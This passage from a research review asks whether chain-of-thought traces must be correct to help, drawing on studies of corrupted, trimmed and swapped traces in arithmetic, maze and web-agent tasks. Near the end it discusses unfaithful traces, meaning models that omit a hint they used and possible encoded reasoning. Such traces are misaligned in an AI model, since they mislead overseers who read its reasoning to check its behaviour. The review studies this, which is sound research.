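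In another comparison, the researchers trained student models on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. Most of the models they tried answered CoTemp QA most accurately after training on these traces and least accurately after training on the short program-made ones. People rated the short traces much easier to understand, with a median of 4.86 out of 5 for how well they explained the answer, compared with 3.31 for R1's. However, R1's traces go through the listed jobs and compare their dates, while the short traces state only the outcome. R1's traces may therefore have helped because they contain more relevant reasoning, even though people found them tiring to read.

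### Training on errors, then rewarding right answers

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which may repair the damage from bad traces. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested this on GSM8K with OLMo-2-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model. To design realistic errors, they sorted the errors in 601 wrong-answer traces from a similar model into six kinds, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step.

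A program then inserted one of these errors into a correct solution and carried it through to the end. In one problem, six students have both brown eyes and black hair, and the correct trace calculates the class size with 6 × 2 = 12 and 12 × 3/2 = 18. If the program changes the division in the last step to multiplication, the step becomes 12 × 3 × 2 = 72.

The researchers paired wrong traces with wrong answers, wrong traces with right answers, and right traces with wrong answers. They put the error in either the first or the last equation and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the training set. They trained 361 versions of the model, one on uncorrupted data and one for each combination of six kinds of error, two positions, three pairings and ten levels of corruption.

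| Fine-tuning data | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.0 |
| Correct GSM8K traces | 43.6 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K traces, all damaged (average) | 13.8 | about 60 |
| Eight correct sums | | 60.9 |
| Eight wrong sums | | 69.3 |

Scores are the share of test problems the model solved in at least one of two attempts. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy fell steadily as the share of damaged examples grew. Examples with right traces but wrong answers did the most harm, which is unsurprising because only the answer is scored, and those with wrong traces but right answers did the least. Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last, presumably because they spoil more of the trace.

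This is a far greater loss than Li and colleagues saw with random digits. Their model was 32 times larger, but the kind of error probably matters too. A model can learn to multiply where it should divide, but random digits follow no rule that it can learn. In line with this, replacing a number in the equation with a random one was the least harmful of the six errors.

The researchers then trained each version with reinforcement learning on the undamaged problems, and almost all the differences disappeared. The worst of the damaged versions ended within two points of the model that had started from correct traces, and accuracy before this stage did not predict accuracy after it.

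The model did as well or better when it was fine-tuned on just 8 to 256 trivial sums. Nearly all of these sets led to higher final scores than any of the GSM8K sets, and whether the sums were right made no consistent difference. In one of the wrong examples, both the trace and the final answer give 655 + 115 as 26.

Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. Eight wrong sums can't teach a model how to solve word problems, so form must explain their benefit. Part of that benefit may come from learning the answer format, since the grader accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, and without fine-tuning the traces were poorly formatted. Even without fine-tuning, the model solved 80.1% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, and the other versions were less than ten points ahead.

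The researchers scored only final answers, so we can't tell whether the traces still contained errors after reinforcement learning. That training gave each version many thousands of chances to replace a bad method with one that reached the right answer. Mostly valid traces at the end would fit the view that valid steps are useful, while persistent errors would count strongly against it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that bad traces are harmless in a finished model.

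### Should developers discard traces with wrong answers?

STaR and many later methods discard traces that end in a wrong answer. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hint Tuning* that this can lower accuracy. Their method teaches a reasoning model to write shorter traces on problems that need less reasoning. After training on 1,000 of its own traces, the model scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another competition. When it was trained on only the 421 traces that ended in a correct answer, it scored 43.3% and 33.3%.

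They explain that wrong attempts still teach the model how to break down problems and check its work. But the unfiltered set was also more than twice as large and contained many more long traces on hard problems, because the model tends to get those wrong. To separate these causes, they would have had to compare the 421 correct traces with 421 traces of similar length and difficulty, chosen regardless of whether the answer was correct.

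Both scores are also very uncertain, because each test has 30 problems and the model seems to have attempted each one only once. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, apparently the same model trained with the same method scored only 32.7% on HMMT 2025, about the same as with the correct-only set in the smaller comparison. Without any of this training, the model scored 73.3% on AIME 2025, well above both versions. The experiment therefore provides hardly any evidence that wrong answers are useful.

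*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) found the opposite for web agents, models that complete tasks by clicking and typing on websites. The study trained Qwen3.5-9B on recordings of Google's Gemini 3 Pro doing such tasks. Gemini also judged which recordings were successful. Training on the 2,322 successful recordings gave a success rate of 41.5% on WebArena, a set of 381 test tasks. Training on all 2,999, including the failures, gave 37.0%, the same as training on only 715 successful recordings.

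Failed recordings contain wrong actions as well as unhelpful reasoning, and the student learns to imitate both. We therefore can't infer from the drop what bad reasoning would do if the actions after it were right. The drop does suggest that adding failed recordings to a training set is not always worthwhile, even though it provides more data.

### Which parts of a trace does a student need?

Lù and Reddy also altered the reasoning while keeping the teacher's actions the same. The teacher wrote an average of about 1,000 characters of reasoning before each action. They trained one student on the full reasoning, one on the actions alone, and two on reasoning cut off after a fixed number of characters.

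| Reasoning in the training data | Success on WebArena (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.0 |
| Full | 41.5 |
| None | 33.6 |
| First 500 characters of each passage | 31.0 |
| First 250 characters of each passage | 26.8 |

The full reasoning accounts for 7.9 of the 10.5 points that the student gained from training. Cutting each passage short removed the whole gain, even though the first 500 characters contain relevant and probably mostly correct text. The students trained on no reasoning and on 500 characters differed by only ten tasks, so the two conditions may be equally effective, but the student trained on 250 characters did clearly worse than the one trained on none.

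Lù and Reddy suggest that students learn to stop in the middle of a thought. Cutting each passage short also removes its end, where the teacher is most likely to decide what to do next. A student that imitates these passages spends tokens on reasoning but never reaches a decision. Extra positions and relevant content are therefore not enough if the useful part of the reasoning is missing.

In a related result, a teacher was given a larger thinking budget, but its visible reasoning did not get longer, and its student succeeded on only 24.4% of tasks. The researchers suspect that more of the teacher's thinking was hidden and that its visible reasoning was mainly summaries, which gave the student less to learn from. This is only a hypothesis, and the teacher also completed fewer tasks with the larger budget.

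Cutting text from the middle can have the opposite effect. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, trained Qwen models on two public collections of long traces, s1K-1.1 and OpenThoughts3. They kept the whole trace, only the beginning, only the end, or both the beginning and end. The table gives the average score on three maths and science tests.

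| Student and data | Whole trace | Beginning | End | Beginning and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, s1K-1.1 | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, s1K-1.1 | 63.9 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenThoughts3 | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, OpenThoughts3 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |

Removing the middle helped in all four comparisons, though by less than two points each time. Keeping only the end was always the worst choice. The beginning usually sets up the problem, and the end relies on that setup.

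Hwang and colleagues found that the middle of a trace often contains repeated checks, dead ends and unnecessary detail. They also removed part of a trace and had a model answer again without any further training. Its answers changed least when the missing part came from the middle. Removing the middle leaves a sudden jump in the reasoning, so a trace doesn't need to be continuous to work as training data. Li and colleagues saw average accuracy fall by four points when they deleted a third of the steps, but they didn't choose steps that were likely to be redundant.

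Training on reasoning that continues after the answer is clear can even be harmful. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,780 traces with right answers and had a language model mark where each one had established its answer. Fine-tuning worked better when they deleted the text after that point. They also found that a model's ability to predict the right answer from the text so far improved over the retained reasoning and worsened over the deleted part. By the measure Lee and Hockenmaier call utility, the later text had a negative effect, even though it came from traces with right answers.

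These trimming studies show that the length of a training trace is a poor guide to its value, because shortening a trace can make it better or worse depending on what is cut. They don't test wrong or irrelevant content.

### What did the student already know?

Some of the pretrained models in these studies had already learned to solve maths problems step by step before they were trained on damaged traces. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 84.8% on MATH-500 and wrote an average of 684 tokens per problem. Because these short solutions already provide much of what a trace can provide, the "original model" in the study by Li and colleagues is not a no-trace baseline, and the 12-point gain measures only the benefit of switching to longer solutions.

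Two other results from the same paper suggest that the switch required little new knowledge. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which here updated fewer than 5% of the parameters, worked about as well as updating all of them. The researchers also let models that had not been fine-tuned attempt each problem several times, and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On olympiad problems, these models matched a single attempt by their fine-tuned versions with 2 to 16 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 10% of these problems even with eight attempts, and it gained very little from training on long traces. Fine-tuning seems to have helped models reason successfully more often when they could already do so some of the time.

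A student model that knows arithmetic can learn from damaged traces to check its work and try another approach, while filling in the right numbers itself. The traces it writes are then mostly right even though its training traces were wrong, so its accuracy is not evidence that a model can answer well without correct steps.

A student that answers accurately after training on bad traces may still write correct traces, or it may write wrong ones and ignore them, as Qwen may have done on bAbI. Only the second case would show that the content of the student's own traces is unnecessary. To distinguish the two, researchers have to check what the student writes, which Bhambri and colleagues did and Li and colleagues did not. Even if the traces are wrong, the student may have learned to answer such questions during pretraining. Researchers can rule that out by training a model from scratch, so that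 everything it knows about the task comes from the traces and answers they give it.

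## What happens when models trained from scratch learn traces from other problems?

A model trained from scratch starts from random weights, so it has no earlier knowledge. Artificial problems also help because the program that generates them can write a correct trace for each one and check every line the model later writes.

Two research teams have trained models from scratch on traces swapped between problems. In mazes, these models did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and sometimes much better. In school arithmetic, they did no better than models trained without traces. The teams share two members, Vardhan Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati, and the arithmetic study follows the maze study's design, so the results probably differ because of the tasks and the training, not because the teams defined swapped traces differently.

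### A search written out as tokens

In the maze task, the model reads a description of a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls, with a start and a goal, and has to answer with a path, cell by cell. The correct traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an *open list* of cells it has found but not yet explored. For each cell, it stores the number of steps from the start and an estimate of the steps left to the goal, which here is the distance ignoring walls. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest sum of these two numbers off the list, marks it as closed and adds its free neighbours, until it closes the goal.

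In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) wrote each of these operations as a few tokens. In their small example, the start is cell (0, 2) and the goal is cell (1, 0).

| Trace | What it records |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | The start joins the open list, with 0 steps taken and an estimated 3 to go |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | A* explores the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | It finds one free neighbour |
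| close 0 1 c1 c2 | It explores that neighbour |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | It finds a cell one step from the goal |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | It finds another |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | It explores (0, 0) |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | It finds the goal after 3 steps |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | The search ends |

The path is (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). Anyone can recover it from the trace by working backwards from the goal, because A* found each cell on the path while exploring the one before it. A correct trace therefore contains nearly the whole answer, but one from another maze gives no information about where this maze's walls are.

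Lehnert and colleagues compared models trained on these traces with models trained only on the solutions. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, 2024) lists the results for 100,000 training mazes of the largest size. A model with 175 million parameters found the exact shortest path 70.2% of the time with traces and 19.3% without. Lehnert and colleagues attributed the gain to computation on demand and to a chain of reasoning grounded in the maze, but they did not test wrong or irrelevant traces, which could have separated the two effects. With a large enough training set, solution-only models matched the weakest trace models but not the stronger ones.

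They also fine-tuned a model on its own shorter traces for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The resulting model, Searchformer, no longer followed A* and produced traces 26.8% shorter than the algorithm's. It still found optimal solutions at least as often as before, so it evidently didn't need to copy the algorithm faithfully to do well.

In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) damaged the traces more directly by randomly removing parts of them during training. Some training examples lost all the "close" lines, some also lost the costs or 30% of the "create" lines, and about 5% lost the whole trace. The model found an optimal path in at least one of 64 attempts on 97.6% of 30 × 30 mazes, compared with 93.3% for a model trained on complete traces. A trace with missing lines breaks the rules of A*, but the remaining lines still describe the maze being solved.

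Dualformer can also answer without writing a trace. In this mode, it found an optimal path in at least one of 64 attempts on 80.0% of the mazes, compared with 30.0% for a model trained only on solutions. Allowing 64 attempts favours a model that varies its answers, as Dualformer does, but Dualformer also scored higher when single attempts were averaged (0.906 against 0.500, where 1 means that every path is optimal). Neither model wrote anything before its path, so training on traces must have improved Dualformer's weights. As in the early distillation studies, training on traces can help even if the model never writes one at test time.

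### Swapping traces between mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes, using correct traces, no traces, or traces shuffled among the mazes. In the shuffled version, a training example contains a maze, then a search through another maze with a different start and goal, then the correct path through the original maze.

They trained on two kinds of maze and tested on five. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have exactly one route between any two free cells. A Drunkard maze is an open cave dug out by a random walk, and a Searchformer-style maze has walls scattered over 30% to 50% of its cells. A path counts as correct if it is legal and reaches the goal, even if it isn't the shortest. The table gives the percentage of correct paths.

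| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, none | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

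On Wilson mazes, the model trained on swapped traces, which come from other problems, scored 73.3 points higher than the model trained without traces and 3.4 points higher than the model trained on correct traces. The 3.4-point difference between single training runs could easily be chance, but the 73.3-point gain could not. Swapped traces therefore helped as much as correct ones, even though they contain no information about the maze being solved.

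The models trained on Searchformer-style mazes did far better with swapped traces than with correct ones, and this result held in repeat runs. From a different random starting point, the models scored 86.8% on Searchformer-style mazes with swapped traces and 64.9% with correct ones, and a new shuffle of the traces gave 86.4%. But the paper has no solution-only model for these mazes, so we don't know how much of the 95.4% on Drunkard mazes came from the swapped traces.

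A program checked the models' own traces by carrying out each operation in turn. It rejected a trace if, for example, a line was malformed, the search entered a wall or closed a cell that wasn't on the open list, or the final path differed from the one the search found. None of the traces from the swapped models passed, usually because the search began somewhere other than the start or ran into a wall.

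These checks also suggest why correct traces did worse. Over all five test sets, 31.1% of the traces from the Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces were malformed, compared with 4.5% for the swapped model. That 26.7-point gap is larger than the 17.3-point gap in average accuracy. A correct trace has to keep thousands of tokens consistent with one maze, while a swapped trace only has to look like a search. Some models ran to the 32,000-token limit without giving a valid solution. So correct − swapped measures the benefit of correct content minus the harm from trying to produce it, and for these models the harm may have been larger.

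### Mixing correct and swapped traces

Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces in a set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy first fell as the share of swapped traces grew, then recovered. When all the traces were swapped, accuracy matched or exceeded its level with none swapped. They conclude from this U-shaped curve that the consistency of traces matters, rather than their correctness.

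The left side of the curve is evidence against the idea that these models ignored the content of their traces. Swapped and correct traces have the same format and come from the same algorithm, and differ only in whether they match the maze. If the models had not used that relationship, swapping a quarter of the traces would have made no difference. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on correct traces learns to copy its path from the trace, while a model trained on swapped traces learns to find the path without it. A model trained on a mixture would have to learn both methods and when to use each.

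The researchers then trained the models further on 10,000 new mazes with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The table shows each model's results on the kind of maze it was trained on.

| Traces in the first training stage | Correct paths before | Correct paths after | Valid traces among correct paths, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
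| Wilson, swapped | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Searchformer-style, correct | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 Wilson, a quarter swapped | 64.7 | 82.5 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
| 50,000 Wilson, half swapped | 61.8 | 87.9 | 81.2 | 73.6 |
| 50,000 Wilson, three quarters swapped | 60.0 | 91.2 | 30.3 | 13.2 |

Every model improved, and those trained on fully swapped traces ended up best. In the Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces, accuracy rose by 33 points while valid traces became much rarer. The share of malformed traces fell from 31.1% to 21.7%, but the share in which the search closed a cell not on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. This would make sense if the final path depended more on completing a well-formed trace than on following the search rules at each step.

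The swapped Wilson model's result (99.5%) is the strongest evidence here that a model can solve a hard task without a trace that a person could use. It is weaker evidence that the trace contained no usable information. Before reinforcement learning, nothing in the training data linked a swapped trace to its maze, but reinforcement learning would have rewarded any link that happened to help, including one that doesn't follow A*'s rules. Valmeekam and colleagues did not test whether such a link had formed, which they could have done by swapping the final model's own traces between mazes just before it answered.

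### The same mazes with a pretrained model

As a check, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, this time with traces that described each operation in an English sentence.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
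| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with their main ones, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% before this training to 98.0%. But that gain includes everything the model learned from the solutions. Compared with solution-only training, the benefit of swapped traces disappeared: they lowered accuracy on four of the five kinds of maze and raised it by half a point on the fifth. Correct traces helped again, adding 21 points on depth-first mazes. All the model's correct paths there followed valid traces, so it did not share the smaller models' trouble writing them. The researchers suggest that Qwen3's pretraining may have included maze problems, which would explain the high solution-only scores.

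### Swapping traces between arithmetic problems

Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a program that generates artificial school arithmetic problems. Here is one of them, slightly reworded:

Each manatee has 18 ilea. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

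All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, so the model subtracts multiples of 23 until the result is between 0 and 22. The correct trace has five steps:

1. Ilea per manatee: 18
2. Manatees per salt marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16
5. Organs per salt marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14

The walruses are a distraction. The problem also doesn't include the number of organs a manatee has, so the model has to infer that it is the total number of glands and ilea.

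The researchers trained models with 12 layers and 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. Each shuffled trace opens with a single jumbled block of tokens and is otherwise intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
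| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

0 is an unusually common answer because a product is 0 whenever one of its factors is 0. A model with no ability to solve the problems could score about 15% by always answering 0, so the 16.5% with swapped traces on 20-operation problems is barely better.

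The swapped model's 81.7% in the first column is lower than the 87.6% for no trace. Both averages are high because most of these problems are short. In a sample of 4,096 problems, 553 had one operation and 55 had fourteen. The swapped model answered nearly every problem with up to four operations correctly, but it scored 66.4% on those with eight, where the no-trace model scored 84.6%. The swapped model did not score higher than the no-trace model at any number of operations.

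In one printed example, the swapped model was given a problem about the bones of a shark. It wrote three sentences about ingredients in canned peas and canned broth, setting each quantity to 0, and then gave the right answer, 11. In another, about lizards and newts in an animal park, it wrote the same three sentences with two variable letters changed and gave the right answer, 7. Like a row of dots, a trace that hardly changes from one problem to the next can't carry a result forward.

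### Why light shuffling did no harm

Shuffling the first 10% of sentences made no measurable difference, although none of the resulting traces was valid. Puduppully and colleagues point out that a trace can therefore be useful without being valid. But the control is milder than "no valid traces" suggests, because the shuffled sentences keep the original names and values, and everything after them is still an ordinary derivation about the right problem.

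The models seem to use the shuffled block as a store of results, though they sometimes take the wrong one. In one printed trace from the model with 30% shuffling, the grammatical sentences after the block use the values 13 and 22 for two quantities that the trace defines only in the block. Both values and the final answer are correct. In another trace, the model takes a 5 from the block where it needed a 19, and the final answer is wrong even though every later sum is correct.

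When the researchers shuffled every sentence, accuracy fell well below the no-trace baseline. On the longer problems, models trained with heavy shuffling mostly failed to stop writing, as some of Wadhwa and colleagues' student models had. The near-zero scores on these problems therefore mainly reflect the difficulty of producing long jumbled text, and are weak evidence about the value of order.

In a separate experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, needed or not. This model scored 86.5% on 15-operation problems, 12 points below the model trained on minimal traces, but 68.7% on 23-operation problems, 11 points above it. Its longer training traces may have prepared it better for longer test problems. This advantage is uncertain because two runs with minimal traces also differed by about 11 points on the 23-operation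 problems, though a second run with the longer traces reached 67.0%. Unneeded steps about the right problem evidently did far less damage than steps about another problem.

### Why did the two studies disagree?

The table lists the main comparisons. Its last column divides the gain from swapped traces by the gain from correct traces, both measured against the no-trace baseline.

| Task and model | No trace | Correct | Swapped | Share of the gain |
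|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, trained from scratch | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 105% |
| Depth-first mazes, Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 | −8% |
| iGSM, up to 15 operations | 87.6 | 100.0 | 81.7 | −48% |
| iGSM, 15 operations | 24.7 | 98.8 | 19.9 | −6% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Puduppully and colleagues retrained their swapped models, and accuracy stayed within five points at every level. The maze researchers repeated only the Searchformer-style models, so the Wilson results come from one run per condition. But a swing from 105% to below zero is far larger than any variation across the repeated runs.

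A trace that holds no information about the problem can give the model more room for parallel work but no extra steps in sequence. In principle, this is enough for mazes. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which points in a network are connected, as long as the shortest paths have at most 3ᴸ steps. With seven layers, that limit is 2,187 steps, more than the 900 cells in the whole grid.

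Finding a route is closely related. In a maze with only one route, a cell lies on it exactly when blocking that cell would cut the start off from the goal. The model could run this check for all the cells at once. The proof doesn't transfer directly, because the simplified transformer reads a table of connections and can attend in both directions, while the maze models read a list of walls from left to right. Still, it suggests that solving a maze doesn't require a long chain of written steps.

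In iGSM, each operation may depend on the result of the one before. The no-trace model's accuracy falls from 98.2% on problems with five operations to 58.2% with ten and 24.7% with fifteen. We would expect this if a 12-layer network had too few layers for the longer chains of operations. Puduppully and colleagues explain the results on unfamiliar problems similarly. A new kind of maze has a different layout on the same grid, while a harder iGSM problem requires more steps in sequence.

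The form of the answer adds to this difference. An iGSM answer is a single number, but a maze answer is a long list of cells, and the model generates each cell using the ones before it. A maze model with a useless trace therefore still writes correct intermediate steps as part of its answer.

The no-trace baseline's 10.0% on Wilson mazes is much lower than what a transformer can achieve without traces. Nolte and colleagues trained an eight-million-parameter model on mazes and solutions, but had it fill in randomly hidden parts of the path instead of always predicting the next cell. It solved 85.5% of the 30 × 30 mazes from Lehnert and colleagues' dataset, compared with 70.2% for the 175-million-parameter model trained with A* traces. On depth-first mazes of the same size, this training method raised accuracy from 18.8% to 93.8%.

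Ordinary training on solutions evidently fails to teach the network a method it could carry out. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the model may be learning a shortcut, citing earlier work by Bachmann and Nagarajan. During training, the model is given the correct path up to each cell, and in a corridor the next cell usually follows from the last two, so the model can predict most of the path without planning. Ye and colleagues found a similar gap between what a network can do and what it learns. Their two-layer transformers were nearly perfect on random graphs like those in training but failed on two separate chains, even though in theory they could handle such chains. The models had learned to rely on how many connections each point has.

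The amount of data may also matter. The maze models were trained on 500,000 mazes, and each iGSM model on about 51 million problems generated during training.

A weak baseline can't be the whole explanation, because the iGSM baseline on 15-operation problems is also weak and swapped traces didn't improve it. But the two explanations together fit every row of the table. Swapped traces helped when the network could in principle find the answer without a meaningful trace but ordinary training hadn't taught it how. They didn't help Qwen3-8B, which had mostly learned to solve the mazes from solutions alone, or the iGSM models, which probably needed more steps than they had layers. This is still a hypothesis, because the Qwen3 experiment also changed the model's size, its pretraining and the wording of the traces.

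A trace swapped in from another maze on the same grid still shows which cells are next to each other, how path costs grow with distance and how a search moves around walls. Learning to predict such traces gives a model more practice with the grid's geometry than solutions alone would. Dualformer shows that traces can improve direct answers in this way, though its traces came from the right maze. Swapped iGSM traces offer similar practice in arithmetic modulo 23, but their names come from another problem, and training the model to guess those names may just use up capacity.

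Neither study can separate this lesson from the effect of extra positions, because neither had a filler condition. Valmeekam and colleagues could have trained a model with rows of dots as long as the A* traces. If that model had also reached 80% on Wilson mazes, the extra positions would explain the gain. If it had stayed near 10%, the swapped traces must have either taught the model something or supplied a format that dots lack. Another useful test would be to train a model to write the swapped trace *after* the path, which would keep the lesson but remove the extra positions before the answer. The maze results show that the trace didn't have to be about the problem, but they don't show that any tokens would have worked.

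### Right answers after invalid traces

Both teams also counted how often models trained only on correct traces gave a right answer after an invalid trace. For the model trained and tested on Searchformer-style mazes, 18.9% of right answers followed an invalid trace. The checker also found many such cases in Lehnert and colleagues' original models.

Correct answers followed invalid traces more often as problems became less familiar. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 67.8% of its paths were correct, and 12.1% of those followed an invalid trace. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 16.2% of its paths were correct, and 48.2% of those followed an invalid trace. In iGSM, the share of correct answers that followed an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 7.5%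 with 20 and 31.6% with 23.

The maze models had not learned a general algorithm. Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested them on grids without walls, where the path is trivial. The models often wrote extremely long traces, and one solved only 5 of 100 such grids. Trace length followed the difficulty of the maze only when the maze resembled the training data, which the researchers take as a sign of approximate recall.

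Valmeekam and colleagues argue that if valid traces reliably predicted right answers, every right answer would come with a valid trace. This gets the comparison the wrong way round. To find out whether validity matters, we have to compare how often valid and invalid traces lead to right answers. Puduppully and colleagues' counts for the 23-operation problems allow this:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Share right |
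|---|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 1,626 | 109 | 94% |
| Invalid trace | 750 | 1,611 | 32% |

Valid traces were about three times more likely than invalid ones to end in a right answer. Trace validity and answer correctness were therefore correlated, but this may be because harder problems cause both invalid traces and wrong answers.

Many of the 750 invalid traces also had only a small flaw. The checker rejected 377 of them because a step used the wrong quantities. In 234 of these, the mistake didn't change the step's value. In one printed example, from a simpler case of the same kind, the trace should add 7 to the number of an owl's organs but adds it to the number of its cells. Both numbers are 0, so every value in the trace is right even though the trace is invalid. In another 119 of the 377, the trace reached a wrong value, but a later step multiplied it by 0. A wrong value carried through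 to the end and happened to give the right answer in only 20 of the 377.

Selecting traces with right answers makes harmless flaws look more typical than they are, because it usually excludes flaws that change the answer. Another 352 of the 750 traces did not parse, so the checker did not examine them further. One printed example from this group is readable except for a single undefined symbol.

An invalid trace can therefore still contain nearly all the intermediate results the model needs, but the swapped models' traces contain none of them. On long iGSM problems, those models did little better than always answering 0, while the model trained on correct traces kept most of its accuracy on 20-operation problems despite its occasional errors.

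## Does a model's answer depend on what its trace says?

Training new models on bad traces shows which properties of a good trace a model can learn to do without, but not how an existing model uses the traces it writes. To test the latter, an experimenter edits a trace the model has written and has the same model answer the same question again using the edited trace.

The effect of removing a trace can look large or small depending on whether the experimenter counts changed answers or lost accuracy. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, removed the traces that Qwen3-4B had written for 2,000 questions. This changed 44.8% of the answers, but accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Some of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another, some corrected a wrong answer, and some only altered the wording.

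### Influence and honesty

A trace can affect the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Anthropic tested whether traces were accurate by adding a hint about the answer to a question and checking whether the model mentioned using it, which it sometimes did not. But a trace that omits the hint may still contain an argument for the hinted option, and the model may base its answer on that argument. A model may also accurately describe a calculation it has already finished internally, in which case deleting the description would not change the answer.

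Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied both tests to the same cases. They took traces that had failed a hint test, replaced each trace with three dots, and checked whether the answer changed. They did not repeat the dots because earlier work had found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. Many traces that fail the hint test do influence the answer by measures like this one. Only influence bears on why traces raise accuracy, so a model's failure to mention a hint is not evidence that the content of its trace has no effect on the answer.

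### Lanham and colleagues' four edits

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues edited the traces that a Claude model wrote for multiple-choice questions by cutting them short, inserting a mistake, rewording them or replacing them with filler.

The first two edits changed the model's answer much more often on some tasks than on others. They had the largest effect on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and LogiQA, a set of logic questions. On some other tasks, the model usually gave the same answer despite the edits. A larger accuracy gain from traces did not reliably mean that these edits changed more answers. Rewording the trace did not remove its benefit, which is evidence against the idea that the benefit comes from a code hidden in the phrasing. Filler did not reproduce the benefit.

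Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its trace for AQuA and LogiQA because it could do little on these tasks without one. They also considered another explanation, that both tasks involve logical reasoning, so the answer follows more obviously from the stated steps. But results on the same task also changed with model size, which favours the explanation based on ability. Larger models tended to ignore their traces more often, presumably because they could answer more of the questions directly. Dependence on the trace therefore varies with both the model and the task, and results for a 2023 model on easy questions are weak evidence about a current model on hard ones.

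### What the answer takes from the trace

Li, Shi and Li ran a much fuller set of controls in October 2026. They used HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where each question requires facts from two or more paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. The model first wrote a trace with all the paragraphs in view. The researchers then changed the trace, and the model gave a short answer with all the paragraphs still in view. The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers for two sizes of Qwen3.

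| Trace supplied at answer time | HotpotQA, 4B | HotpotQA, 14B | MuSiQue, 4B | MuSiQue, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 48.0 | 53.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |
| Its final line only | 46.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
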